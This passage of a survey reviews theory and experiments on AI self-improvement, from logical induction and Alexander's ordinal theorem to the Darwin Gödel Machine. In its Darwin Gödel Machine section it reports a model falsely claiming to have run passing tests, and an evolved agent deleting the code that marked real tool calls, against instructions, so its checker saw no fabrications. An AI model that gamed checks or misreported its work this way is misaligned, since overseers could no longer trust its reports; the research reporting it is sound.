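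The self-trust theorem rules this out. Roughly, it states that

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > *p*) ≳ *p*

where φ is a statement and ≳ means that any shortfall shrinks to zero as time passes. Suppose the inductor now assigns 20% to some conjecture. If it learned that it would later assign more than 95%, it would assign at least about 95% now. It doesn't have to know what its later reasoning will be. This is a probabilistic substitute for "whatever my successor proves is true".

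The formula needs one correction. Let φ be "my future self will assign this sentence less than 50%". If the inductor learns that its future self will assign φ exactly 50%, it can conclude that φ is false. The theorem therefore assumes that the inductor gets only approximate information about its future probabilities. If it learns only that its future probability for φ will be extremely close to 50%, it assigns φ roughly 50%.

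A logical inductor can also learn to trust a formal theory. If PA is consistent, an inductor that uses PA comes to expect that PA has no proof of a contradiction shorter than *n* million symbols, or than any other length that a program can calculate from the day's number *n*. It never becomes certain that there is no such proof of any length, because PA cannot settle that question. An agent that only needs its successor's proofs to be reliable up to some length could do without that certainty.

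All these results hold only in the limit. The self-trust theorem covers an infinite sequence of statements, one for each day, and gives no day by which the shortfall becomes small. A logical inductor remains one even if its prices on the first billion days are changed in any way. These results therefore give no guarantee to an agent deciding about its first successor.

No program can calculate, for every provable statement and every level below $1, a deadline after which the inductor's price for the statement stays above that level. Such a program would let us decide whether any given statement is provable, which no program can do in general. We would search for a proof while watching the statement's price. The search would eventually find a proof if one exists. If none exists, the price settles below $1, so we would eventually see it below some level after that level's deadline.

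Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend the program for practical use and call its running time "abysmal". It also makes no decisions. The theorem is about a program's trust in its own later beliefs, so it doesn't cover a successor with a different design.

### Agents with no reason to rewrite themselves

Demski and colleagues define trust in terms of decisions rather than beliefs. An agent trusts a later version of itself if it wouldn't prefer to modify that version, given the chance. They describe an agent by its policy, which assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. Each observation includes the agent's memories.

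Some actions are self-modifying, meaning they force the policy to include particular responses. Each has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but modifies nothing. If a robot can rewire its circuits with a soldering iron, the counterpart is pretending to use the iron. Suppose the robot's policy is to rewire itself on Monday and take the south road on Tuesday, but the rewiring makes it take the north road. The effective policy, which gives the same outward behavior without any self-modification, is to pretend to solder on Monday and take the north road on Tuesday. The model assumes that every policy has exactly one effective policy, so self-modifications cannot form a cycle. It also assumes that they always succeed.

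The agents follow updateless decision theory, which the computer scientist Wei Dai introduced in 2009. Such an agent takes the action it would have committed to before it knew what situation it would face. The standard example is a game with Omega, a being that predicts the agent perfectly and tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Agents that pay gain $45 on average. An agent that reconsiders after seeing heads will refuse, so before the toss it has a reason to rewrite itself into one that pays. An updateless agent doesn't need the rewrite because it would already pay.

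In the simplest version, the agent compares all possible policies and chooses the best one in a single step. Demski and colleagues prove that this agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy if policy fairness holds, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on its effective behavior. Policy fairness allows a world that punishes agents for walking east, since they can walk another way, but not one that punishes them for being written in C++.

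Every self-modifying policy has an effective policy, which leads to the same behavior without self-modification. By policy fairness, the two have the same expected utility, so the self-modifying policy can't be better than every policy without self-modification. But the agent may be indifferent between the two, and then nothing stops it from rewriting itself.

Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because an agent that makes all its choices at once never has to trust a later decision. Choosing a whole policy is also impractical, since 20 possible observations with 10 actions for each already give 10^20 policies. A powerful agent has to do some of its thinking when it meets a situation, and the Vingean principle is about that kind of agent.

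### Choosing one action at a time

In Dai's original version of the theory, an agent chooses only its response to the current observation and treats its other choices as uncertain. This can go wrong when the agent has to coordinate its choices. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button. The experimenters then erase its memory of the choice, tell it that this is the second try and ask it to choose again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules throughout.

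Pressing green on both tries is best, since it earns $10. But suppose the agent believes there is a 90% chance that it presses red on the other try. It then expects $4.50 from pressing red and $1 from pressing green, so it presses red. It reasons the same way on the other try and ends up with $5. It will press red whenever it thinks the chance of red on the other try is above two thirds. If on the first try it could press green and also rewire itself to press green on the second, it would be sure of the $10, so it has a reason to modify itself. The problem arises only because the agent knows which try it is on. If the two situations looked identical, it would be choosing for both at once and would press green.

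Demski and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming policy coordination. This means that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent must judge each action in that policy to be at least as good as its own action in the same situation. The button agent violates this assumption because it judges each green press to be worse, even though pressing green twice is the better policy.

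If policy fairness and policy coordination hold, an agent that chooses one action at a time never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Policy fairness makes the agent's effective policy as good as its actual one. Policy coordination then requires the agent to judge each action in the effective policy at least as good as the self-modifying action it was considering. No action in the effective policy is self-modifying, so self-modification has no advantage.

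Demski and colleagues criticize their own theorem because assuming coordination means assuming most of what they wanted to show. They write that the agent trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". They therefore prove another version, in which the agent reasons about how it will make its later decision. This version needs five assumptions. In the table, "argmax" means the option with the highest value.

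| Assumption | What it requires | In the robot's case |
|---|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | A rewrite changes the response to exactly one other observation, and the new response isn't itself a rewrite | Rewiring on Monday can fix Tuesday's road and nothing else |
| Fine-grained fairness | A rewrite has the same expected utility as its harmless double, given that the agent will respond in the new way anyway | Rewiring is worth as much as pretending to, given that the robot will take the north road |
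| Faith in joint argmax | The agent expects at least as much from the second action that a joint search over both choices would select, without knowing which it is, as from the best known pair | The robot doesn't know which road the search will select, but expects to do at least as well as with the best road |
| Action coordination | The agent is certain that this joint search selects the same second action as it would choose separately | The best road in a plan for both days is the one the robot would choose on Tuesday |
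| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent is certain that it will follow its decision rule | The robot is sure it will take the road its rule selects |

The proof shows that rewiring is worth no more than the robot's best ordinary action on Monday:

1. By fine-grained fairness, rewiring is worth the same as pretending to rewire, given that the robot will take the north road.
2. This is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary action on Monday and any action on Tuesday.
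3. By faith in joint argmax, the robot expects at least as much if it knows only that it will take whichever road the joint search selects.
4. By action coordination, that is the road it would choose on Tuesday anyway.
5. By knowledge of its decision procedure, it already knows that it will make this choice, so it gains nothing by fixing the choice on Monday.

This result satisfies the Vingean principle, since the robot doesn't know which road it will take. But Demski and colleagues admit that faith in joint argmax comes close to violating the principle. They compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

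Suppose the robot values the north road at 8 and the south road at 6, but thinks there is a 10% chance that its search will select the south road by mistake. Relying on the search is then worth 7.8 on average, so the robot would do better to rewire itself to take the north road. More generally, an agent that doubts its own future calculations has a reason to fix its choices in advance.

The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations. Demski and colleagues present all their theorems as preliminary sketches and suggest logical induction as a starting point for a more realistic version. But a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so an updateless agent that relied on them would keep commitments based on nearly arbitrary judgments.

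Demski and colleagues want the agent to use what it learns later when doing so helps. In one variant of the game with Omega, the coin may be biased and the agent sees some practice tosses first. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after those particular tosses, the agent should pay if it thinks the chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega considers every set of practice tosses that might have occurred, the agent should ignore the ones it saw and pay as in the original game. Nobody has yet worked out how to apply this to facts an agent learns by thinking, and Demski and colleagues only conjecture that a theorem will follow.

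### Testing the assumptions

Developers can check whether a system meets the restriction of limited self-modification by looking at which rewrites it can make. Current AI systems would fail, because retraining a neural network can change its response to a huge number of inputs at once. Demski and colleagues call the restriction severe and expect that it can be weakened, but they think some limit will remain for agents that learn, because an agent never observes all the consequences of a permanent change.

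The other assumptions are about the agent's expectations, which may be wrong. A robot that is confident enough in a poor planning program can satisfy all of these assumptions, and it will then see no reason to replace the program. The theorems therefore don't prove that a later version deserves the agent's trust.

The button game could test coordination. Experimenters could give a language model the two choices in separate conversations, so that it doesn't remember the other one, and tell it which try it is on. Pressing red both times would suggest a lack of coordination, although the experimenters would have to infer the model's expectations from its answers. Passing would show little about other situations, all of which the assumption also covers. To test faith in joint argmax, experimenters could offer a system the chance to fix a later choice in advance, for a small penalty and with no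 new information expected in the meantime. A system that accepts presumably doubts its later decision. Knowledge of the decision procedure is an idealisation, since no physical machine can be certain that it will follow its program.

Fairness is easier to test, by comparing the results of two programs that behave alike but work differently. The proofs need only half of the fairness assumption, that a rewrite is worth no more than the same behavior without it. If developers shut down any system they catch rewriting itself, the world is unfair but the theorems still hold.

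The theorems can fail if rewriting brings a benefit of its own. For example, new code might produce the same actions with half the electricity, which saves money without changing the effective policy. The model also doesn't penalize time spent thinking, so an agent gains nothing from finding the best action faster. The theorems describe when an agent has no reason to change, but leave out the gains in speed and efficiency that could make its successors smarter.

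## Alexander's theorem that a certified successor knows less

The results on proof and probability concern whether an agent can trust its successor, not which of the two is more intelligent. The mathematician Samuel Alexander compared the intelligence of an agent and its successor using a measure based on ordinals. In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019), he proved that a system scores higher than its successor if it knows the successor's code and knows that the successor is truthful. He took this as evidence against an intelligence explosion. In *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (2020), he gave a less formal proof and explored a way around the result.

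### A measure built from programs that print programs

Alexander's systems are highly simplified. A system "knows" a fact if it would state that fact when told to spend eternity stating everything it knows. It is truthful if everything it knows is true.

The measure uses programs whose only output is other programs. Alexander calls a program a notation if everything it prints is also a notation. The simplest is the program "End", which stops at once and counts as a notation because it prints nothing that could break the rule. Each notation stands for the smallest ordinal greater than the ordinals of everything it prints.

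| Program | What it prints | Its ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| End | Nothing | 0 |
| Print "End" | The program above | 1 |
| Print "Print 'End'" | The program above | 2 |
| A loop that adds another "Print" each time | All the programs of this kind, one after another, forever | ω |
| Print the loop | The loop program | ω + 1 |

Alexander takes the smallest collection of programs that fits his rule. That collection excludes a program that prints its own code, because the program's ordinal would have to be greater than itself.

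A system's score is the smallest ordinal greater than those of all the programs it knows to be notations. If it recognizes only the first three programs in the table, it scores 3. Alexander argues that naming large ordinals takes intelligence. Anyone can add another "Print", but writing the loop requires noticing a pattern, and going much further requires new ideas. No system can recognize every notation, because a program that printed them all would also be a notation and would have to print itself.

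### The proof

Suppose a truthful parent builds a truthful successor, and the parent knows both the successor's code and its truthfulness. Alexander's proof then runs as follows:

1. From the successor's code, the parent can write a program P that prints every program the successor would ever list as a notation.
2. The parent knows that the successor is truthful, so it knows that everything P prints is a notation.
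3. A program that prints only notations is a notation, so the parent knows that P is one.
4. P's ordinal is the smallest one greater than those of all the notations the successor knows. By definition, that is the successor's score.
5. The parent's score is greater than the ordinal of every notation it knows, including P. The parent therefore scores higher than the successor.

For example, if the successor knows only the notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on, it scores ω. P prints all of these, so P's ordinal is ω and the parent scores at least ω + 1. The parent never has to run the successor. It can paste the successor's code into a general program that simulates a system listing notations, so the proof holds even if running the simulation would take far too much computation.

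If each system in a chain certifies the next in this way, the scores fall at every step. A sequence of ordinals cannot fall forever, so the chain must end. Alexander applies the same reasoning to a system that rewrites itself and to one that picks its successor at random from a known list. A parent that picks at random can know that its choice is truthful only if it knows that every candidate is truthful.

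If the first system in a chain scores ω or above, the theorem sets no limit in advance on the chain's length. It also allows one parent to build a series of better and better systems, whose scores could be 1, 2, 3 and so on forever if the parent scores at least ω.

### What happens without each condition

The formal version assumes perfect deduction, meaning that a system knows everything that follows from what it knows. The parent needs only a short deduction to carry out the proof, but under this assumption the score doesn't measure speed. If a successor can prove in an afternoon a theorem that would take its parent a thousand years, both count as knowing it. Alexander's theorem therefore doesn't rule out a speed explosion while the chain lasts, and he accepts that a successor may be much faster than its parent and better at solving practical problems. He compares the chain to the hydra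 game, in which the monster seems to grow while the player is winning.

Perfect deduction is an idealisation, but Alexander describes how one might apply the measure to real systems. An experimenter would instruct each system to state only facts in a fixed formal language and then cut off all its inputs. One system might output "A" and "if A, then B" but never "B", and another might output "1 = 0". Alexander would score only systems without such faults. Even for those, a finite experiment could give only a lower bound on the score, and the experimenter would have to know which of the listed programs really were notations.

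The proof requires the successor to be truthful without exception. If the successor mistakes one self-printing program for a notation, P prints that program too, and P is then not a notation. A parent that knows its successor is right 99.9% of the time therefore cannot take the second step of the proof. Alexander argues that a system designing a highly intelligent successor should make sure that the successor doesn't believe mathematical falsehoods. But a designer with that aim can still fail, and no number of correct answers from the successor would show that the designer had succeeded.

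Knowledge of the code is easier to check. Alexander thinks a system that designed a successor without help would know its code, and cites Gödel's remark that a creator "necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures". The proof requires the text of the code but no understanding of how it works, so a complete copy of a neural network and the software that runs it would be enough.

The theorem is harder to apply to a successor that keeps learning. In one of Alexander's examples, an agent learns of a large ordinal from a math professor it trusts. A successor that meets such a professor could overtake a parent that never does. Alexander replies that at any given moment the successor has made only finitely many observations, and that someone could tell the parent about them. The theorem then applies to the better-informed parent, but it doesn't show that the original parent could never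 build a successor that would later know more than the parent did.

The theorem doesn't apply if the parent doesn't know that the successor is truthful, because the parent then hasn't certified it. In the simplest case, a system that knows its own code prints an exact copy of itself, which has the same score. The original cannot know that the copy is truthful, because the theorem would then give the original a higher score than the copy. The logician W. N. Reinhardt had already shown in 1985 that no system of this kind can know both its own code and its own truthfulness.

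For the theorem to apply, the parent must also trust its successor's claims that a program is a notation. Such claims are logically complex because they concern everything the program will ever print, everything those outputs will print, and so on. The theorem doesn't apply to a parent that trusts its successor only about simpler claims, so it is compatible with infinite chains of theories that each prove the next consistent.

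The last condition is the measure itself, which counts only mathematical knowledge. Alexander grants that a system could be good at solving problems but poor at ordinals, and says that a name like "mathematical-knowledge-level" might fit the score better. The proof also doesn't depend on who built whom. An ideal reasoner might know little mathematics but have the code of a far more capable system and know, on good authority, that everything the system claims is true. By the theorem, this reasoner would score higher than the system, because it knows that the system's whole list of notations is correct and the system doesn't. The theorem shows that certifying a system gives the certifier an extra piece of knowledge, which may have little to do with the ability to design anything.

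Alexander also proves a version that doesn't mention the measure: there is no infinite chain of these ideal systems in which each one knows the next one's code and knows that it is truthful. Readers who reject his measure must still accept this conclusion, but it is weaker because it allows each system to be better at programming than its parent for as long as the chain lasts.

### Two parents with secrets

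Alexander avoids the theorem by having two systems each write part of a successor and keep that part secret from the other. Neither knows the complete code, so the theorem doesn't prevent the successor from scoring higher than both. Alexander argues that if the parents trust each other, both should be able to trust the successor. He compares this to the Knight–Darwin law in biology, which holds that no line of organisms can continue forever with only one parent in each generation. Even a plant that normally fertilizes itself may cross with another if a storm damages the part that shields the pollen.

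This escape has hidden conditions too. The parents must ensure that their parts are compatible without seeing each other's work. If one part numbers a list from 0 and the other reads it as starting from 1, the successor may give false answers even though each part is correct by its own convention. The parents also need separate origins. If a single system built both parents and can work out the successor's code and truthfulness from theirs, the successor scores lower than that system. Alexander suggests that people who worry about losing control of AI might therefore limit the variety of systems they build, in the extreme case to just one.

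Secrecy helps by keeping the parents from learning from their successor, but it doesn't let them write any code that one of them couldn't have written alone. Suppose the successor scores higher than both parents, and one parent then reads the other's part. The successor hasn't changed, but if the parent still knows that the successor is truthful, the theorem implies that the parent now scores higher than the successor. Reading the code must therefore have raised the parent's score.

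### Building what one cannot certify

A system can also build a stronger successor without a partner if it gives up certification. A system that reasons in a sound theory T (such as ZFC, if ZFC is sound) and knows its own code can write a copy of itself with one more axiom, "T is consistent". The successor's theory is also sound, and it is stronger than T. Adding the axiom takes no insight, because a simple program can write it from the rules of T.

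The successor can take the same step, and so can every system after it. No system in this chain can certify its successor, because proving the successor's theory consistent would also prove the system's own theory consistent.

On Alexander's measure, however, the first successor only ties with its maker. Suppose the successor uses the new axiom to prove that some program *p* is a notation. The maker can prove the same about a cautious version of *p*. In that version, *p* checks whether one number encodes a contradiction in T, the programs it prints check the next number, and so on at each level. Any program that finds a contradiction prints nothing. If T is consistent, the cautious version has the same structure as *p*, so it is a notation. If T contains a contradiction, the printing ends after finitely many levels, so the cautious version is still a notation. The maker can prove both cases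 without knowing which one holds. Since T is in fact consistent, the cautious version has the same ordinal as *p*.

The maker can raise its successor's score by adding a stronger axiom, which states that every program T proves to be a notation really is one. This axiom is also true if T is sound. With it, the successor knows that the program listing all of its maker's notations is itself a notation, a step that only the parent can take in Alexander's proof. The successor therefore scores higher than its maker. Alexander asks whether an AGI can create a more intelligent one and answers, under his assumptions, "Not without outside help". By his own measure it can, provided that it doesn't have to know that its successor is truthful.

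This is weak evidence for an intelligence explosion, because a system with one extra axiom would write much the same programs and letters as before. It shows only that improvement is still possible when certified improvement is ruled out.

*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* proposes systems that add axioms more freely. When a search for a proof gets stuck on an intermediate claim, the system creates two candidate successors, one with the claim as an axiom and one with its negation. If the old theory could have settled the claim with more time, one candidate is inconsistent and the other can prove nothing new, though some of its proofs may be shorter. If the old theory could never have settled the claim, both candidates are consistent. The system has no general way to tell these cases apart, so it has to develop several candidates and discard any it finds to be inconsistent. But if the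 claim is about arithmetic, one of the two candidates has a false axiom even when both are consistent, and searching for contradictions will never reveal which one.

### Arguments from undecidability

Alexander's theorem is about a system and one particular successor. Other arguments against self-certification use Rice's theorem of 1953, which is about all programs. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

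*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) includes the standard proof, which relies on Alan Turing's discovery that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. Suppose a checker could determine whether any given program plays perfect chess. To find out whether some program M stops, we could write a new program that first runs M and then plays perfect chess. The new program plays perfectly if M stops, but never makes a move if M runs forever. We could therefore use the checker to determine whether any program stops, which Turing showed is impossible, so no such checker exists.

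*The Relativity of AGI* uses Rice's theorem to argue that a system cannot in general verify its own generality or its successor's, and calls self-improvement schemes that depend on such verification "ill-posed". Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, similarly prove that no procedure can decide, for every successor a system might write, whether it reaches a given level of performance. They also prove that a suitable self-modifying program can turn itself into any other program by going through all possible texts one by one. Such a system could reach a better successor but might not recognize it. Zhang and colleagues add that if an outside judge selects the successors, the system doesn't need to predict which will be better, but it then depends on the judge.

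The LessWrong post *design implement and verify* objects that this kind of argument proves too much. Rice's theorem also implies that no program can decide for every program whether it adds two numbers, yet programmers write such programs and can prove them correct. A designer can keep to programs it is able to analyze instead of judging every possible program. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a checker that approves a program only after a proof, though such a checker will reject some good programs. The Gödel machine's proof searcher works this way.

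Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that there is no general way to decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. But they point out that designers can build provably aligned systems from a finite set of operations that they have proved to be aligned. They also want every system to be guaranteed to stop after finitely many steps. A programming language can easily ensure this by requiring every loop to fix its number of repetitions before it starts and allowing no other kind of repetition. It may be harder to ensure that a combination of aligned programs is also aligned. A program that writes persuasive letters and one that looks up addresses may each be harmless, but together they could run a fraud.

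The argument in *The Relativity of AGI* has another gap. Its definition covers only systems that stay within fixed limits on time and computing power, but the proof of Rice's theorem needs a program that may run for any length of time before it starts its task. If a system must finish every task within a fixed time, a tester can estimate its average score as closely as necessary by running it on enough tasks. A language model performs a fixed number of calculations for each token it produces, so one could in principle check its next token for every prompt of a given length. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10^5000 prompts of 1,000 tokens, so the obstacle is the amount of computation needed to check them all.

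*The Relativity of AGI* also makes a statistical argument that doesn't need Rice's theorem. A finite test cannot reliably distinguish two sets of tasks that differ only in rare cases. If a system fails on one task in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random tasks has about a 90% chance of including none of the failures.

Keeping to programs that one can analyze may also sacrifice some ability, and Rice's theorem doesn't determine how much. Alexander's theorem still applies if a designer analyzes its successor well enough to know that everything it will ever claim is true, so the successor will score lower than the designer. Developers who accept a successor because it does well in tests avoid both results, since they don't judge every possible program or establish that the one they chose is always truthful.

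## The Darwin Gödel Machine: testing in place of proof

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that rewrites its own code and judges each new version by its score on programming tasks. A coding agent is a language model with ordinary software that lets it read, edit and run code. The researchers dropped the Gödel machine's demand for proof because, for most changes to such an agent, nobody can prove that the change will help. For example, a new tool for running tests may help in one setup but confuse the model in another.

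### One cycle

The system starts with a single agent and keeps an archive of versions. Each cycle runs as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive at random, favoring agents with high scores and few working children. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has nine working children is about as likely to be picked as one that solves 20% and has none.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
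3. The parent carries out the proposal by editing a copy of its own code. The edited copy is the child.
4. The child tries 10 tasks. If it does well enough, it tries 50 more, and the strongest children may get a longer test.
5. The child joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

A Gödel machine can't return to an earlier version of itself, so a bad rewrite can ruin it. The Darwin Gödel Machine can recover from a bad rewrite because it keeps the parent in an archive and can always branch from it again. Recovery requires being able to test a copy in isolation and discard it, which is easy for software on a benchmark but harder for an agent whose actions have lasting effects.

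### What the experiment found

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 cycles on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of problems from real Python projects, and an agent solves a problem if its code passes hidden tests. Polyglot has smaller tasks in several programming languages. The table compares the best agent from the full system with the best agents from three reduced versions.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
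|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, so each edit builds on the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Every edit builds on the best version so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The third row is the most important for recursive self-improvement. In that version, agents still accumulate better tools, but the agent that edits them never improves. It gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, so at most 11 of the 30 points came from agents getting better at editing agents. A SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 with the full system and $10,000 with the reduced versions. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its lead there is probably not just luck.

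The archive mattered even more, because without it one poor edit made every later improvement harder. A rule that accepted only improvements would have rejected two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, because they scored below their parents.

The improvements were the kind a programmer might make. The first agent could only replace whole files, while later ones could view selected lines and replace a particular piece of text. Later agents also made several attempts at a task and used a model to choose the best.

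The language model inside the agents stayed the same, so all the gains came from the software around it. The agents also could not change the outer loop, which picked parents, ran tests and maintained the archive. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents could eventually rewrite this loop or train a new model, but say that both would take much more computing power.

Judging agents by their test scores introduces four conditions. Scores must track real ability, better coders must also be better at improving coding agents, tests must stay practical to run and informative as agents improve, and gains must carry over to other tests.

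### Whether the score tracks ability

Picking the highest scorer from many agents favors lucky ones. About half of the 80 new SWE-bench agents could still edit code. If 40 agents each had a true success rate of 20% and tried 60 tasks, there would be a 59% chance that at least one solved 19 or more (32%). Luck can't explain a rise to 50%, but it can inflate the winner's score. On Polyglot, the best agent beat the starting agent by 24 points on the 50 tasks used to select it, where it scored 38.0%, but by 16.5 points on the full benchmark, where it scored 30.7% and the starting agent scored 14.2%.

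A score can also rise because an agent defeats the test. Zhang and colleagues found this in a side experiment in which the system tried to stop the model from falsely claiming to have used tools. In long sessions, the model sometimes wrote that it had run tests and they had passed, when it had run none. The software added special markers to the record whenever the agent really used a tool. If the model's own text contained these markers, the checker flagged it as an imitation of a tool call.

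One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by detecting and removing some of the false reports. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two edits in its lineage. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions not to change the markers, so the checker detected no false reports even though the model could still invent tool use. The agents could not see the checking code during this run, and Zhang and colleagues report that such cheating was more common when they could.

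In the main experiment, the model that proposed improvements could see the hidden tests for the failed task. An agent could have exploited this by storing answers in its code. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and code changes and found no sign of it.

The benchmark itself can also be flawed. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). OpenAI said that models had seen some of the problems during training, which lets a model score well by remembering an answer. It also said that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions, which can happen when a solution differs from the one the test's author expected.

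Memorization doesn't invalidate the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain, because the starting agent and the best agent used the same model and so had the same memorized solutions available. But better editing tools might have produced part of the gain by helping the model reproduce those solutions. If tests reject correct solutions, selection may also favor agents that guess what the tests accept. Researchers could check for both problems by writing new tasks after the model's training has ended and having people inspect rejected solutions.

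### Whether better coders build better coders

Zhang and colleagues state the second condition openly. They assume that an agent that scores higher on coding tasks is also better at modifying itself, since modifying itself is a coding task. If that assumption holds, the score measures both how well an agent codes and how well it can improve its successors.

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) tested how well each agent's score in a finished run predicted the best score among its descendants. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 would mean none. For the Darwin machine, the correlation was 0.285 on a 60-task part of SWE-bench Verified and 0.383 on Polyglot. For a similar system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, it was 0.444 and 0.274. Even the highest of these accounts for only about 20% of the variation in descendants' best scores.

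These figures may overstate the connection, because descendants inherit their ancestor's code. A strong agent with no ability to improve other agents would still tend to have strong descendants.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore chooses parents by the combined success rate of each agent and its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 40 of 60 tasks but its descendants solve 60 of 180, while agent B solves 30 of 60 and its descendants solve 108 of 180. If both had the same number of children, the Darwin machine would favor A. The Huxley machine favors B, because B's combined rate is 57.5% and A's is 41.7%.

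The family's record predicted the best descendant better, with correlations of 0.778 and 0.626. These figures give more weight to agents with more test results. When every agent counts equally, the lead on SWE-bench is much smaller, 0.512 against the Darwin machine's 0.406. The Huxley machine's best agent solved 56.7% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks and the Darwin machine's solved 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The Huxley machine had a clearer advantage in computing time, using 517 processor-hours while the Darwin machine used 1,231.

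Wang and colleagues also prove that a system could imitate a Gödel machine if it knew exactly how good each agent's best descendant would be. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that every modification uses the same amount of resources, and that searching for proofs uses none. The last assumption sets aside the original machine's main practical difficulty. A real system also has to estimate the quality of descendants it hasn't built yet.

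*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes skill at a task from skill at improvement. An agent that gets better at writing poetry, the paper points out, doesn't necessarily get better at editing its own code. Each of the paper's agents has two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that rewrites both parts. The researchers let these agents evolve on two jobs: predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper, and designing rewards that teach a simulated robot to walk. They then moved the agents to a new job, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems.

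To measure directly how well one system can improve another, the researchers froze the meta agent, gave it 50 attempts to produce a better grader, and recorded the gain in the grader's test score. The table shows the median gain over five runs, on a scale where 1 means that every grade matches the experts'.

| Parts taken from the earlier jobs | Gain after 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.000 |
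| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

Skill at improvement can therefore grow and carry over to a new field, separately from skill at the task. But the starting grader scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so part of the gain came from fixing that. When the meta agent could also keep improving, an unevolved agent reached 0.610 after 200 attempts and the transferred agents reached 0.640, but the difference was not statistically significant. The evolved meta agents improved faster at first, but the experiment doesn't show that they could reach a higher final level.

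This is close to the measurement that Chalmers's proportionality thesis requires, but it covers only one step with one fixed language model, not a chain of generations.

### Whether tests stay cheap and informative

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, while running one on 60 Polyglot tasks with a different model cost about $5. A full SWE-bench run took two weeks. Better agents also tended to cost more per task, partly because techniques such as making several attempts use the model more often.

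A benchmark also becomes less informative as agents improve. Suppose we want a test with a 5% chance of approving a useless change and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. It needs about 43 tasks for each version to detect a drop in the failure rate from 50% to 25%, but about 1,200 to detect a drop from 3% to 1.5%, which is also a halving. Polyglot has only 225 tasks. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an agent that solves 96.9% of them, which leaves seven unsolved.

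Developers can write harder tasks, but someone must then check that the new tests are correct. Another approach is to screen agents with a judge that uses less compute. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which uses a reviewer agent to assess work on each Polyglot task before the full benchmark runs. The reviewer evolves with the coding agent. This may reduce testing, but it makes the reviewer's quality another condition.

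### Whether gains survive a change of test

Zhang and colleagues tested their best agents on benchmarks that had not been used to select them. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%. Transfer was weaker in the other direction, with the agent that evolved on Polyglot scoring 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent.

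Zhang and colleagues also put different language models into the same software. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. But on Polyglot, the evolved software raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%, or about three tasks in 225. The gain with Claude 3.5 Sonnet was similarly small. They take the results as evidence that the improvements generalize across models, but the Polyglot figures are weak support. The evolved software may compensate for weaknesses in the model it evolved with that the Claude models don't share.

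The Huxley machine's best agent kept much of its gain on new problems. In a longer run, its score on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested it on a related benchmark, excluding the tasks the two share. It scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the agent it started from.

Liu and colleagues later found a case where improving an agent on one test made it worse on another. They ran the Huxley method on Polyglot tasks with a newer model, and the agent's score rose from 50.8% to 77.9%. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of repository problems, the same agent's score fell from 16.7% to 13.3%.

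Their own system, the Mendel Gödel Machine, gives the agent more evidence before each edit. The Huxley method shows it one failed attempt. The Mendel method may show it attempts at two different tasks, or an attempt at the same task by an agent from another branch of the archive. A weakness that appears in two tasks is less likely to be specific to one of them. With the same number of tests and edits, this method reached 93.2% on the Polyglot tasks and raised the SWE-bench Pro score to 26.7%. Liu and colleagues caution that they could do only a few repeat runs, so some of the difference may be due to chance. Whether gains transfer seems to depend on how the system chooses its edits. Developers can check for transfer in each new version by keeping some tests in reserve.

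### Judging answers better than producing them

When there is no test to run, a system can try to improve from data it generates. A language model writes many answers, a judge keeps the ones that look right, and the model trains on those. The judge may be the same model. People often say this works only if the model judges answers better than it produces them.

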